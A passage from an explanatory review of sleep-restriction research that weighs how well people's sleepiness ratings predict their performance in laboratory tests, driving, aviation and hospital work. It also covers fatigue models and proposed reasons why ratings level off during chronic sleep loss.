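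To compare models, the researchers used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with each added variable. Lower is better, and only differences between models of the same data matter. For the PVT, the main results were:

| Information used | AIC | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake | 985 | 44% |
| Accumulated sleep loss | 899 | 51% |
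| Alertness rating | 586 | 53% |
| Rating and hours awake | 417 | 58% |
| Rating and accumulated sleep loss | 196 | 65% |
| Phase, hours awake and accumulated sleep loss | 194 | 66% |
| All four | 79 | 73% |

The sleepiness rating was the best single predictor of a person's performance, better than anything an employer could work out from a schedule. Adding the rating to circadian phase, hours awake and accumulated sleep loss raised the share of variation explained from 66% to 73%, so it contained some information that the other three did not. Adding sleep loss to the rating improved the prediction more than adding hours awake did, as one would expect if people's ratings fail to reflect the full effect of many short nights.

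Circadian phase is hard to measure outside a laboratory, but leaving it out weakened the PVT model relatively little. With the other three predictors, the model had an AIC of 107 and explained 68% of the variation. An employer with a sleep diary, the time of waking and a rating would therefore have most of the information the researchers used.

The rating was also the best single predictor on the other two tests. On two-digit addition, the best model combined the rating with circadian phase, and adding time awake or sleep lost did not improve it. On digit-symbol substitution, as on the PVT, the best model used all four predictors. However, the three objective measures together predicted digit-symbol scores better than the rating alone.

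The abstract calls the sleepiness rating a "weak predictor", although the model that used only the rating explained 53% of the variation (56% according to the text). A model can explain this much of the variation overall and still make large errors for individuals. In the worst case, this one underestimated a person's mean reaction time by more than 13 seconds. With all four predictors, the largest underestimate was 1.1 seconds.

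The percentages also depend heavily on whether the curves allow for individual differences. When the researchers fitted one curve to everybody, the share of variation explained fell from 73% to 40%. An employer has no personal curve for a new employee, so the lower figure is a better guide at first. Even 40% may be too high, because the researchers had only 17 people and judged the models by how well they fitted the existing data.

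The ratings were least accurate when chronically sleep-restricted people took the PVT during the biological night, even if they had woken only 2 to 10 hours earlier. Zhou's team had also found the largest mismatch at night. A night-shift worker who slept during the afternoon could easily feel refreshed while her attention is poor.

The way people were asked to rate their sleepiness, rather than poor self-knowledge, may explain some of the errors. Marking a line takes a few seconds, and people may have been describing how alert they felt at that moment rather than how well they could concentrate for ten minutes. Bermudez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate their ability to stay alert through a ten-minute task. Other researchers have had people sit quietly for a minute before giving a rating, so that they have time to notice how sleepy they are.

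### Finding out in advance who will lapse

If predictions improve so much with personal information, an employer might try to collect it beforehand. The differences between people are large. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* describes 160 young adults who missed a night's sleep. The most vulnerable quarter averaged between 30.6 and 52.8 lapses per PVT, and the most resilient quarter between 0 and 13.6.

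One option is to predict how someone will cope with one kind of sleep loss from how they coped with another. Rupp, Wesensten and Balkin (2012), in *Trait-like vulnerability to total and partial sleep loss*, had 19 adults stay awake for 63 hours and also spend seven nights with only 3 hours in bed. The two conditions were two to four weeks apart, and their order varied. Before each, the volunteers spent 10 hours a night in bed for a week so that nobody started with a large sleep debt.

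People who performed badly without sleep also performed badly during a week of three hours in bed a night. The intraclass correlation between the two conditions was 0.89 for lapses, 0.88 for a working memory task and 0.68 for arithmetic. Mood was consistent too, at 0.91 for vigour and 0.73 for fatigue. Each correlation compares a measure with itself, so it doesn't show whether people who felt worse also performed worse. Three hours in bed is so little that the week may have resembled total deprivation, and the result may not apply to someone who gets six hours a night for months.

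*Robust stability of trait-like vulnerability or resilience* (Yamazaki and Goel, 2019) also reports stable individual differences, in a larger sample. But testing every worker after a night without sleep is hardly practical for an employer. A PVT taken when the worker is rested would be much easier.

In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, Lo, Ang and colleagues (2022) tried this with 57 adolescents aged 15 to 19 in a boarding school. After two nights with 9 hours in bed, they had five nights with either 5 or 6.5 hours, two recovery nights with 9 hours, and three more short nights. They took the PVT three times a day.

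In the first week, lapses increased by about 1.8 a day in both groups. In the second week, they increased by 4.8 a day in the 5-hour group and 1.9 a day in the 6.5-hour group. So the weekend of longer sleep didn't prevent the 5-hour group from deteriorating faster in the second week.

Teenagers who lapsed more when rested got worse faster in the first week of short sleep. Each additional lapse at baseline went with a daily increase 0.16 lapses larger. The pattern reversed in the second week, when each additional baseline lapse went with a daily increase about 0.29 lapses smaller, a figure implied by combining the results for the two weeks. Those who started badly may have had less room to get worse by then, but the study can't confirm this.

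The researchers also used a mathematical model of each teenager's full spread of reaction times to estimate drift rate, the speed at which a person accumulates the information needed to respond. A low drift rate at baseline did not predict how fast lapses rose in the first week, but it predicted a sharper deterioration from the first week to the second. A test taken when rested may therefore help identify who is at risk, but which score is useful seems to depend on how long the short nights continue. The evidence that baseline lapses are predictive in the first week is also fragile, because Lo's team tested 18 relationships and this one was only moderately significant (P = 0.02).

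### Feeling sleepy without rating one's work as worse

Simulated night shifts offer another way to test ratings, because they put people's working hours out of step with the body clock, which researchers call circadian misalignment. Chellappa, Morris and Scheer (2018), in *Daily circadian misalignment impairs human cognitive performance task-dependently*, tested 13 people without shift-work experience on both a normal schedule and one shifted by 12 hours for several days. The volunteers rated their sleepiness and their performance.

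On the shifted schedule, people's slowest reactions became slower for the first three days and recovered on the fourth. Their sleepiness ratings followed much the same course. Over these few days, the ratings also predicted how well people sustained their attention from session to session, but did not significantly predict addition, digit-symbol or tracking scores.

The volunteers did not rate their own performance as clearly worse, and these ratings predicted none of the test scores. But a volunteer who thought she was doing as well as before would have been right about the addition and digit-symbol tests. Scores on both stayed level on the shifted schedule, while on the normal one they improved by about 12%. Practice probably hid the harm, as it did on arithmetic in Van Dongen's experiment. The ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that the volunteers knew they were sleepy but didn't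 realise their work was suffering.

In *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers*, Chellappa, Morris and Scheer (2019) repeated the comparison in people who regularly worked shifts. Those whose sleepiness increased more on the simulated night shift also had larger increases in lapses (r = 0.85) and larger declines in tracking (r = 0.90). Their ratings of their own performance again did not change significantly between the schedules and did not correlate significantly with any test.

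These strong correlations seem to come from only about seven people, judging by the statistics published with the results. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.3 to almost 1. The paper also reports identical correlations with PVT performance for sleepiness and sleep efficiency, 0.86 for the slowest reactions and 0.85 for lapses. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.

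Finding no relationship for self-rated performance is even less informative. With only seven workers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to reach significance, so they could have judged their performance quite well without the study detecting it. The 2018 experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of rating can behave differently, but it was also small, with 13 participants.

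## Drivers, pilots and shift workers judging their own fitness

A lapse that is harmless during a PVT can send a driver off the road. To avoid that, drivers have to notice that they are sleepy, realise how dangerous this is, and pull over. Driving studies suggest that most people notice their sleepiness when asked about it, that some underestimate the danger, and that many keep driving even when they know they are very sleepy.

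### Noticing sleepiness at the wheel

Reyner and Horne (1998), in *Falling asleep whilst driving*, had 28 experienced young drivers sleep for only five hours, then drive a stationary car along a dull projected road for two hours the next afternoon. Every 200 seconds the drivers gave a KSS rating and said how likely they were to fall asleep in the next few minutes. The researchers recorded a major incident whenever all four wheels left the lane. In their earlier work with brain recordings, drivers who left the lane this way had almost always been asleep.

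There were 80 major incidents in 56 hours of driving, and 83% of them happened when the driver's rating was 8 or 9. The few that happened when drivers reported no sleepiness came within 15 minutes of an 8 or 9, so these drivers apparently thought the sleepiness had passed. Twelve drivers who did not feel sleepy at the start later had a major incident. All of them reported sleepiness first, and they spent an average of 43.5 minutes at 7 or above before the incident. The standard error of 13.8 minutes implies a standard deviation of about 48, so some must have had much less warning than average.

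Williamson, Friswell and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2014 with 60 drivers who had slept for less than five hours, and they describe it in *Can we convince tired drivers to take a break from driving?*. Drivers who thought it even possible that they would fall asleep in the next few minutes were over four times more likely to crash, according to *Driver fatigue* (2012), the team's own account for its university, UNSW.

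In *Feeling sleepy?* (Anderson, Cai and colleagues, 2023), sixteen night-shift workers drove a minivan on a closed track for two hours after a night of sleep and again after a night of work. A safety observer with a second brake rode with them, and they stopped every 15 minutes to rate themselves. After the night of work, six or seven of them (the paper gives both figures) had at least one near-crash in which the observer had to brake. In the 15 minutes before every near-crash, the driver had given a KSS rating of at least 7 and had said that falling asleep was at least possible.

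The researchers measured how well ratings predicted events using the area under the curve (AUC). For near-crashes, this is the probability that a driver's rating was higher before a randomly chosen 15-minute period with a near-crash than before one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The KSS had an AUC of 0.90 for near-crashes, but only 0.65 for lane deviations and for microsleeps (defined as at least three seconds of slow brain activity).

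The low figure for lane deviations is weak evidence that the drivers misjudged their sleepiness. They deviated 105 times after a night's sleep and 117 times after a night's work, so most deviations probably had little to do with sleepiness, and a sleepiness rating could hardly have predicted them. Microsleeps are stronger evidence, because there were 23 after the night of work and only five after the night of sleep, yet the ratings predicted them only moderately well. People may know that they are sleepy but not realize that they are about to fall asleep.

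Only 11 fifteen-minute periods contained a near-crash, and the reported percentages suggest that the analysis of cut-offs used just six of them. About a quarter of the periods without a near-crash also followed a rating above the best cut-off, so most high ratings were false alarms. That is acceptable in a safety rule, but a driver who ignores her sleepiness will usually not have a near-crash, and so may learn to ignore it again.

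Symptom reports worked about as well as KSS ratings. Struggling to keep one's eyes open and blurred vision each predicted near-crashes with an AUC of 0.91. Reports of the head dropping did not predict them, perhaps because near-crashes usually happened before drowsiness reached that stage. Anderson and colleagues advise drivers to find somewhere safe to stop when they notice any signs of sleepiness, or even occasional trouble keeping their eyes open.

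In *I think I'm sleepy, therefore I am*, Cai, Manousakis and colleagues reviewed 34 driving studies and concluded that drivers are aware of their sleepiness. Drivers' sleepiness ratings were more closely related to physiological signs of drowsiness than to driving performance, and the relationship was stronger in simulators than on real roads. Horne and Anderson co-wrote the review, so it isn't an independent check on their experiments.

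A more basic limitation of these experiments is that the researchers repeatedly asked people how sleepy they were. Reyner and Horne had drivers rate their sleepiness about 36 times in two hours, and acknowledge that this may have made the drivers more aware of it. Ordinary motorway drivers get no such prompts. The experiments show that people can recognise their sleepiness when asked, but not how often they would notice it unprompted.

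*Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives* (Gaspar and Carney, 2023) cites interviews in which 60% of drivers who had fallen asleep and crashed said they had felt moderately drowsy at most. But such drivers may understate their drowsiness because they fear prosecution or losing their insurance cover. People also tend to remember falling asleep poorly. Reyner and Horne note that laboratory volunteers typically deny having slept if someone wakes them within two minutes of falling asleep.

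### The same rating from good and bad drivers

The strongest counter-evidence comes from comparing drivers with each other. In *Poorer objective but not subjective driving performance* (2025), 32 adults stayed awake for 29 hours and completed five simulated drives of an hour each, rating their sleepiness and their driving every ten minutes. The researchers then used steering and crash data to classify 16 drivers as vulnerable to sleep loss and 16 as resistant.

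The vulnerable drivers did not rate themselves significantly sleepier, or their driving significantly worse, until the last drive, after 25 hours awake. Each additional point on either scale was associated with about three times as much steering impairment in the vulnerable group as in the resistant group. Ratings correlated with driving, so people probably noticed some of their own decline. But the vulnerable drivers apparently didn't know how much worse they were than other people who gave the same rating. With 16 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings, but one advantage is that participants rated their performance as well as their sleepiness.

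Age seems to matter on the road, as it did in the three-week laboratory experiment by Zitting and colleagues. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, Cai, Manousakis and colleagues (2021) tested 33 people on a track after 29 hours awake. Sleepiness ratings rose in both younger and older drivers, but the younger ones left their lane far more often.

Gaspar and Carney compared drivers' sleepiness ratings with their eyelid closures. The 90 volunteers had slept normally the night before, got up at about 7:00, and started a simulated 150-mile motorway drive at 23:00 or 02:30. At four points they gave a KSS rating, and the researchers measured from video for how much of the preceding minute or so the drivers' eyes had been shut.

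| Driver's KSS rating | Low drowsiness by eyelids | Moderate by eyelids | High by eyelids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 25% | 63% | 13% |
| Moderate (5–7) | 17% | 65% | 18% |
| High (8–9) | 7% | 63% | 30% |

Gaspar and Carney conclude that drivers' self-ratings often matched the eyelid measure poorly and were most accurate at moderate levels. But the eyelid measure put 64% of all periods in the moderate category, so drivers who chose their ratings at random would have seemed about as accurate at that level. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since high drowsiness by the eyelid measure was more than twice as common among drivers who gave high ratings as among those who gave low ones.

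The eyelid measure was probably not correct every time it disagreed with the sleepiness ratings. The ratings were significantly related to how much the car weaved within its lane (P = 0.04), but the eyelid measure was not (P = 0.25). These results don't establish that the ratings were the better guide to how well someone is driving, but they give no reason to prefer the eyelid measure.

### Knowing the risk and carrying on

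Some of Reyner and Horne's drivers knew they were very sleepy but did not realise they were likely to fall asleep. On 18% of the occasions when drivers rated their sleepiness at 8, they said falling asleep was unlikely or very unlikely. When they rated it at 9, they always thought falling asleep was at least possible. Williamson's team likewise found that drivers estimated their likelihood of crashing less accurately than they rated their sleepiness.

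Even drivers who recognise the danger don't always stop. Gaspar and Carney's volunteers passed a simulated rest area about every 20 minutes. To imitate the pressure of a real journey, the researchers offered them a bonus of a dollar for each minute they saved, up to $50, and told them they would lose all their pay if they crashed or left the road. *Drowsiness and Decision Making* (2023), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the experiment, reports that about half took no break. Of those who did stop, about 40% gave tiredness as the reason.

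*Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives*, a summary on the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's website, reports that more than 75% of drivers who rated themselves extremely drowsy and had the chance to stop kept driving. Self-rated drowsiness was still the main predictor of taking a break. Nobody in the experiment crashed or left the road, so the drivers who continued because they expected to finish safely were right.

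Williamson's team tested incentives more directly by offering 90 drivers $100 for a two-hour simulated drive. The drivers had again slept for only about four and a half hours. One group lost $20 each time they crashed, left the road or crossed the centre line. Another group lost $20 for each minute over two hours, and a third group faced no penalty.

| Penalty | Drivers who stopped | Average time stopped, whole group | Average touches of the lane edge |
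|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 30 | 129 s | 86 |
| For unsafe driving | 12 of 30 | 41 s | 30 |
| For lateness | 2 of 30 | 0.2 s | 55 |

The researchers conclude that incentives can persuade tired drivers to take more breaks, and they tentatively suggest that well-timed breaks explain why the safety group drove better. Their figures don't support this. Only one more driver stopped in the safety group than in the group without a penalty, and the safety group spent less time resting. It seems more likely that these drivers tried harder. The lateness penalty had a much clearer effect, almost eliminating stopping among drivers who were just as sleepy as the others. A lorry driver with a delivery slot to meet is in a similar position.

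Sleep Review's *People keep driving even when sleepy* describes a study in which people who admitted to driving while sleepy at least once a month were nearly three times as likely as other drivers to have a serious accident over three years. The association remained after further analysis, although people who knowingly drive when sleepy may well take other risks too.

### One bad night and many short ones

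Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had slept badly once, or had simply stayed up late:

| Study | Drivers | Sleep before the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Reyner and Horne | 28 | One night of 5 h |
| Williamson and colleagues, 2014 experiment | 60 | One night of less than 5 h |
| Anderson and colleagues | 16 | 0.4 h on average after a night of work |
| *Poorer objective but not subjective driving performance* | 32 | None, up to 29 h awake |
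| Gaspar and Carney | 90 | A normal night, then a drive after 16 to 20 h awake |

These drivers had an obvious change to notice. In the experiments on repeated short nights, participants felt sleepier early on, but the feeling then levelled off. The driving studies therefore don't contradict Van Dongen's finding, and they can't show that a driver would be equally aware of her state after two weeks of short nights. Anderson and colleagues warn that the link between sleepiness and performance may weaken under chronic sleep loss.

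Suppose a haulage company follows the track study and stops any driver who reports a KSS of 7 or more at the depot. After several 4-hour nights, Rabat's and Verhoef's volunteers averaged 5 or less, so a typical member of either group would pass the check and start driving. Her rating might still reach 7 during a long, monotonous drive, in time to warn her, because ratings rose steadily over the two hours on the track.

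There is some evidence that chronic sleep restriction impairs driving. The review *The effects of sleep loss on young drivers' performance* includes a forced desynchrony experiment in which a sustained loss of three hours' sleep led people to cross lane markings more often, even in ten-minute simulated drives. This finding doesn't show whether they noticed the change.

### Pilots and hospital staff

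Mishra, Tripathy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cumulative sleep restriction and subsequent recovery sleep* that aircrew are more likely to lose sleep gradually over a working week than all at once. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, defines fatigue as a state of reduced mental or physical performance capability. By this definition, a pilot who says she isn't fatigued is judging her performance, not just describing how she feels.

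*The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation* (van Klaren, Maij and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of Portuguese airline pilots in which 90% reported severe fatigue and 59% reported significant daytime sleepiness. The most tired pilots may have been the most likely to reply, and pilots who want shorter hours have a reason to emphasise their fatigue. A survey also can't show whether the pilots who felt most tired performed worst. Still, the results don't suggest that pilots generally believe they are well rested.

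The effect of short sleep is hard to isolate, even in a small workplace experiment. Van Klaren and colleagues tested 14 employees of a Dutch aerospace institute, none recruited as pilots, on a normal working day and again after they had got up three hours early. The early start cut their sleep from 7.1 hours to 4.9, and they rated themselves sleepier. They also consumed more caffeine, about 257 milligrams compared with 217. Everyone did the normal day first, so practice could have hidden some of the harm. The researchers also excluded each person's unusually slow PVT responses from the final analysis, although sleep loss tends to cause slow responses.

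Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research on healthcare workers who drove home after an extended shift. Of the drives on which something went wrong, 91% had begun with a KSS rating above 6. We can't tell from this how well the ratings predicted trouble, because we don't know how many workers with the same rating got home without any. If nearly everyone felt sleepy after a long shift, a rating above 6 would precede nearly every bad drive even if it had no predictive value.

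The workers themselves also reported the driving problems. Someone who feels terrible may notice or remember more near-misses, which would strengthen the apparent link between feeling sleepy and driving badly. The review *Unsafe commute driving behaviour among healthcare workers* warns that studies in this field often rely on a single question, such as whether the person feels drowsy while driving home, and that the answers may be distorted.

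Observational studies of this kind also miss people who acted on their self-assessment, such as a nurse who felt too sleepy to drive and took a taxi. Coffee can help some workers more than others, and the wish to get home can keep people driving when they feel unfit. None of these results shows how well hospital doctors judge their own clinical work at the end of a long shift.

### Hours limits and the duty to declare oneself fit

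Limiting working hours is the simplest way to reduce dependence on self-assessment, but it addresses only part of the problem. Horne and Reyner (1999) argue in *Vehicle accidents related to sleep* that time of day affects a driver's sleepiness as much as the length of the drive, yet the rules covered only the length.

The US rules for passenger airline crews, 14 CFR Part 117, take account of both. The maximum duty period without extra pilots on board to share the flying ranges from 9 to 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. Beforehand, each crew member must have at least ten consecutive hours of rest, including an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. But a pilot trying to sleep in a hotel at the wrong time for her body clock may get much less than eight hours.

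Section 117.5 adds self-assessment to these limits. Crew members must report for duty rested and may not accept an assignment if they are too fatigued to carry it out safely. Before each flight, they must state that they are fit for duty. If a crew member reports being too fatigued, the airline may not let them continue.

This is a harder judgment for a pilot than the one drivers made in the track study. Their ratings predicted near-crashes in the next 15 minutes, whereas a pilot has to predict how she will perform at the end of a flight that may last many hours. In Dorrian's simulated night shifts, people judged their performance less accurately before a test than after it. A pilot who has just had a long sleep may feel and perform well at check-in but deteriorate quickly later in the night, as Cohen's volunteers did.

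People are also less likely to declare themselves unfit when doing so has bad consequences. Williamson's lateness penalty of only $20 a minute almost stopped sleepy drivers from resting. A pilot who declares herself unfit may delay a flight and leave a colleague to take her place, so an airline that wants honest answers has to make it easy to decline duty. Fixed limits on duty and rest remain important because they protect both pilots who don't notice their fatigue and those who notice it but don't report it.

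### Fatigue models and fitness tests

Part 117 allows an airline to depart from the standard limits if the regulator approves a fatigue risk management system that is at least as safe. Such systems often include a fatigue model, a program that estimates alertness from recent sleep, hours awake and the time of day. Schedulers can run a planned roster through the model, find the duties with the lowest predicted alertness, and change them before anyone flies. The model doesn't use pilots' ratings of their own sleepiness, so its estimates aren't skewed when a pilot has got used to feeling tired.

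A fatigue model's main weakness is that it predicts the performance of an average person. The model by Bermudez's team became much less accurate when it didn't allow for individual differences, even though the researchers knew exactly when their volunteers were in bed. An airline often has to guess its pilots' sleep times from the roster. A fatigue model is therefore better suited to comparing two rosters than to deciding whether a particular pilot is fit to fly tonight.

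A short test at the start of a shift measures the individual directly. The ten-minute PVT detects sleep loss well in the laboratory, but few employers would want to run it before every shift, and Antler and colleagues found that the three-minute version is no substitute. Kosmadopoulos, Sargent and colleagues (2015) note in *The efficacy of objective and subjective predictors of driving performance* that a simple test's sensitivity to sleep loss may change over the day.

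An employer also needs a rested baseline for each worker, because a worker who is already short of sleep when she sets her baseline can easily match it later. To justify sending someone home, a test would have to predict a crash or a medical error, which is a higher standard than detecting sleep loss.

Continuous monitoring would avoid some of these problems, since a PVT captures only one moment and people can't take it while flying or driving. Van Klaren and colleagues tried electrodes worn around the ear. Alpha activity, a brain rhythm that tends to increase with sleepiness, rose at several electrodes after short sleep and a day's work, but it did not correlate with the KSS or PVT speed at any electrode. The researchers say the device needs further work before anyone can use it to detect fatigue in the field.

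## Explanations of why sleepiness ratings level off

If people's sleepiness ratings stay flat while their performance gets worse, they may have got used to feeling tired. Their sleepiness may instead have stopped increasing while something they can't feel continues to harm their performance. They may also miss their own errors, or the rating scale may not capture what they feel. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they have different implications for how to correct the ratings.

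### A shifting reference point

To rate her sleepiness, a person has to compare it with something. After the first short night, she probably compares it with how she normally feels, and the difference is obvious. By the tenth, she has been tired for days, and if she compares how she feels with those days, she will report little change. The feeling may also fade as she gets used to it, as a constant smell does. Alternatively, she may feel just as sleepy but use the rating scale differently, so that a 4 comes to mean "normal for this week".

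If this explanation is right, sleepiness ratings should respond mainly to changes from recent days, and some findings fit that prediction. When Banks's team kept five people awake after five short nights, the participants' ratings rose sharply. Belenky's 3-hour group felt normal after one longer night, although they were still slower than at baseline.

However, the reference point would have to move very fast. In Van Dongen's experiment, a large part of the two-week rise in ratings came after the first short night, so the levelling-off began within days. The slow brain waves of deep sleep also levelled off, even though they don't depend on what a person remembers about feeling rested. Bermudez's volunteers rated their alertness on a plain line, which should be easier to reinterpret than a scale with a description at each step, yet their ratings fell considerably over three weeks.

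The later experiment by Banks's team comes closest to testing whether a rested day restores the old reference point. If it does, volunteers who had 12 hours in bed between the two runs of short nights should have rated the second run worse than those who had only 4 hours did. The two groups' ratings did not detectably differ. This is weak evidence against a shifting reference point, because the 12-hour group had only ten people and the 4-hour group eight.

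### Fast and slow processes

Another possibility is that the ratings are accurate. Sleepiness may depend on a process that responds quickly to short nights and then levels off, while performance also depends on a slower process that keeps getting worse.

Homeostatic sleep pressure should behave like the fast process. Van Dongen and colleagues calculated that average daytime pressure would settle within a few days at about 133% of its normal level with 4 hours in bed, and at 112% with 6 hours. These predictions did not differ significantly from measurements of theta waves, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen as sleep pressure builds. But lapses departed further from the predictions each day, especially in the groups with less sleep, so the researchers suspected a third process besides sleep pressure and the body clock.

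The theta evidence is weak because theta activity did not differ significantly even between 4 and 8 hours in bed. Theta activity may have been too noisy to show a build-up.

Van Dongen (2008), in *Individualized Biomathematical Modeling of Fatigue and Performance*, a report to the US Air Force, put the idea of a slower process into equations. McCauley and Kalachev (2009), in *A new mathematical model for the homeostatic effects of sleep loss*, presented the model in a journal the following year. The 2008 report gives the equations in matrix form. Multiplied out, and without the subscript that numbers the days, they are:

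While awake:

dp/dt = α₁₁p + α₁₂u + β₁(t)

du/dt = α₂₂u + β₂(t)

While asleep:

dq/dt = σ₁₁q + σ₁₂v + γ₁(t)

dv/dt = σ₂₂v + γ₂(t)

Each equation gives the hourly rate at which a quantity changes.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Impairment while awake, in PVT lapses |
| q | The same impairment continued through sleep, when nobody can measure it |
| u, v | The slow quantity while awake and while asleep, which pulls impairment up or down |
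| α₁₁, σ₁₁ | Negative numbers that act as a brake, so impairment doesn't grow without limit unless the slow quantity does |
| α₁₂, σ₁₂ | How strongly the slow quantity drives impairment |
| α₂₂ | The growth rate of the slow quantity while awake, 0.00743 per hour |
| σ₂₂ | Its rate of change while asleep, −0.0397 per hour, so it shrinks |
| β₁, γ₁ | The effect of the body clock on impairment |
| β₂, γ₂ | A possible effect of the body clock on the slow quantity, set to zero when the researchers fitted the model |

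Impairment does not change at the moment a person falls asleep or wakes up, but the slow quantity drops by 19.8 units at sleep onset and rises by the same amount on waking. Van Dongen estimated these values from the average lapses in the 2003 experiment, treating time in bed as sleep.

The slow quantity is 29.9 when a rested person wakes, and it grows to 34.2 over 18 hours awake. At bedtime it drops by 19.8 units to 14.4, and six hours of sleep reduce it to 11.3. The 19.8 units return when she wakes, so she starts the next day at 31.1, which is 1.2 higher than the day before. With 20 hours awake and four asleep, she starts it at 32.5, which is 2.6 higher.

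Repeating the calculation gives very different results for the two schedules:

| | 6 h of sleep | 4 h of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the slow quantity on the first day | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Increase on the 14th day | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Slow quantity on waking after 14 days | 39 | 64 |
| Level at which it would eventually settle | 42 | About 290 |
| Time to get halfway there | 7 days | 68 days |
| Extra lapses per test on waking after 14 days | About 4 | About 14 |

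With six hours of sleep a night, performance declines for a couple of weeks and then nearly levels off. With four hours, it declines almost linearly. In theory it would eventually level off too, but only once the person was missing nearly every signal on the test.

In the fitted model, impairment falls within an hour or two of sleep onset to a level set by the slow component. A 4-hour night therefore clears almost all of the fast component, and the impairment that remains on waking comes from the slow one. If people mainly feel the fast component, they could wake up feeling tolerably well and still perform badly.

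There is also a threshold at 20.2 hours of wakefulness a day, where growth during the day balances shrinkage at night. Someone who sleeps less than 3.8 hours a day never reaches a stable level, and her impairment eventually accelerates.

The model explained 72.4% of the variation in the group averages, compared with 22.6% for the standard model of sleep pressure and the body clock. With the same parameter values and only an overall rescaling, it explained 72.2% in Belenky's experiment, which the researchers had not used to fit it. Belenky's 3-hour group also declined at an increasing rate, as predicted. The match with the 5-hour group is less convincing. Van Dongen's 2008 report describes that group as levelling off, but under the fitted parameters the group should have completed only about a third of its eventual decline in a week.

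The model also predicts fewer lapses than researchers observed with 6 hours in bed. Van Dongen attributes the difference to a few unusually impaired volunteers. A revised version in *The dynamics of neurobehavioral impairment and recovery sleep* (McCauley, McCauley and colleagues, 2024) still predicts too few. This is a serious weakness, since many more people sleep 6 hours a night than 4.

The equations do better on recovery. The excess-wakefulness model predicts that a day with 18 hours awake adds to the harm even after a run of days with 20 hours awake, whereas the equations allow some recovery. In the later Banks experiment, people who had 6 hours in bed after five 4-hour nights recovered somewhat, and those who had 4 hours or less got worse.

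The 2009 model covers only performance. *Fatigue risk management based on self-reported fatigue* extended it to sleepiness ratings because ratings and performance change at different rates. In the 2024 version, lapses rise almost linearly over a run of short nights, while KSS ratings level off after a few days. Both patterns matched the later Banks experiment, which McCauley and colleagues had not used to fit the model. However, they had fitted it to Van Dongen's KSS ratings, which also level off. The test therefore shows that the pattern carries over to new volunteers, but it doesn't explain why the slow process affects feelings of sleepiness less than performance.

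A biological mechanism might fill that gap. McCauley and Kalachev suggest adenosine, a chemical that promotes sleep and whose effects caffeine counters by blocking its receptors. *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance* (Phillips, Klerman and Butler, 2017) states that sleep loss raises both the concentration of adenosine and the number of one type of adenosine receptor in parts of the brain. The change in concentration could be the fast process and the change in receptor number the slow one. But researchers have linked adenosine to sleepiness as well as to poor performance, so extra receptors should presumably make people feel sleepier too. Adenosine could therefore explain why performance keeps declining, but not why sleepiness ratings level off.

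Rabat's experiment may be a problem for the whole explanation. If the men's ability to stay awake kept falling after their ratings levelled off, their sleepiness was still increasing.

### Impaired monitoring

Healthy people are normally very good at catching their own mistakes. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes an experiment in which people corrected a wrong key press after an average of 179 milliseconds, less than half the 382 milliseconds they took for an ordinary correct response. They could not have reacted that quickly to something on the screen, so they must have used an internal signal. People also tend to respond more slowly on the trial after a mistake.

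If sleep loss weakens this signal, tired people should notice and correct fewer of their errors, and probably slow down less after making one. The error-awareness experiments give some evidence that people notice fewer of their errors after several short nights. A worker who doesn't notice many of her mistakes has less evidence that her performance is declining.

This could explain poor performance judgements, but it explains sleepiness ratings less convincingly, because people can feel sleepy without noticing an error. The brain's responses to errors also tend to shrink after total sleep deprivation, yet sleepiness ratings in Van Dongen's sleepless group kept rising almost linearly. The errors Vidal and colleagues discuss are also wrong actions rather than lapses.

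Sleep loss might instead make people less aware of their bodies, including signs of sleepiness such as heavy eyelids. Asaoka, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Relationship between sleep variables and interoceptive awareness in daytime workers*, a survey of 461 Japanese day workers. Workers who reported more daytime sleepiness said they noticed bodily sensations slightly more but were also more inclined to ignore discomfort. Awareness was not significantly related to how much sleep they lost during the working week.

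Asaoka and colleagues suggest that bodily awareness may explain why sleepiness ratings and objective measures disagree in people with chronic sleep loss. Their results might help explain why some people report sleepiness more readily than others. They do not support the idea that short nights dull awareness, because workers who lost more sleep did not report less bodily awareness. However, the workers lost less than two hours of sleep a week on average, far less than laboratory volunteers do, and the survey did not measure performance or changes over time.

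### Unstable attention

David Dinges's state-instability hypothesis may explain why people overlook lapses in particular. Under this hypothesis, the brain's sleep-starting mechanisms repeatedly interrupt a tired person's effort to stay attentive, so she alternates between responding almost normally and briefly not responding at all.

Suppose a sleep-restricted person lapses 15 times in a ten-minute psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), for one second each time. That is a very poor score, but she has been unresponsive for only 15 of 600 seconds. If someone asks how she feels, she answers between lapses, and she may remember little of them. This fits Reyner and Horne's observation that people often deny having slept briefly.

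On this view, people should judge their typical speed better than the number of signals they missed. The 2018 experiment by Boardman's team fits the part about speed, but testing the part about missed signals would require asking people directly about their lapses. In Belenky's experiment, even the fastest responses slowed, which shows that people are not quite normal between lapses.

Unstable attention alone can't explain how the ratings changed over time. They rose most at the start, when lapses were still rare, and kept rising during total sleep deprivation, when lapses were frequent. Something other than lapses must determine how sleepy people feel. The hypothesis does explain why lapses can increase without raising the ratings.

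### Coarse scales and masking

The scales might hide a rise in sleepiness. A person between two steps on the KSS has to choose one, and she may keep choosing it while she slowly gets sleepier. But this matters less for group averages. In a group of 13 people who give several ratings a day, a steady rise in sleepiness would push some of them to the next step each day, and the average would rise slowly.

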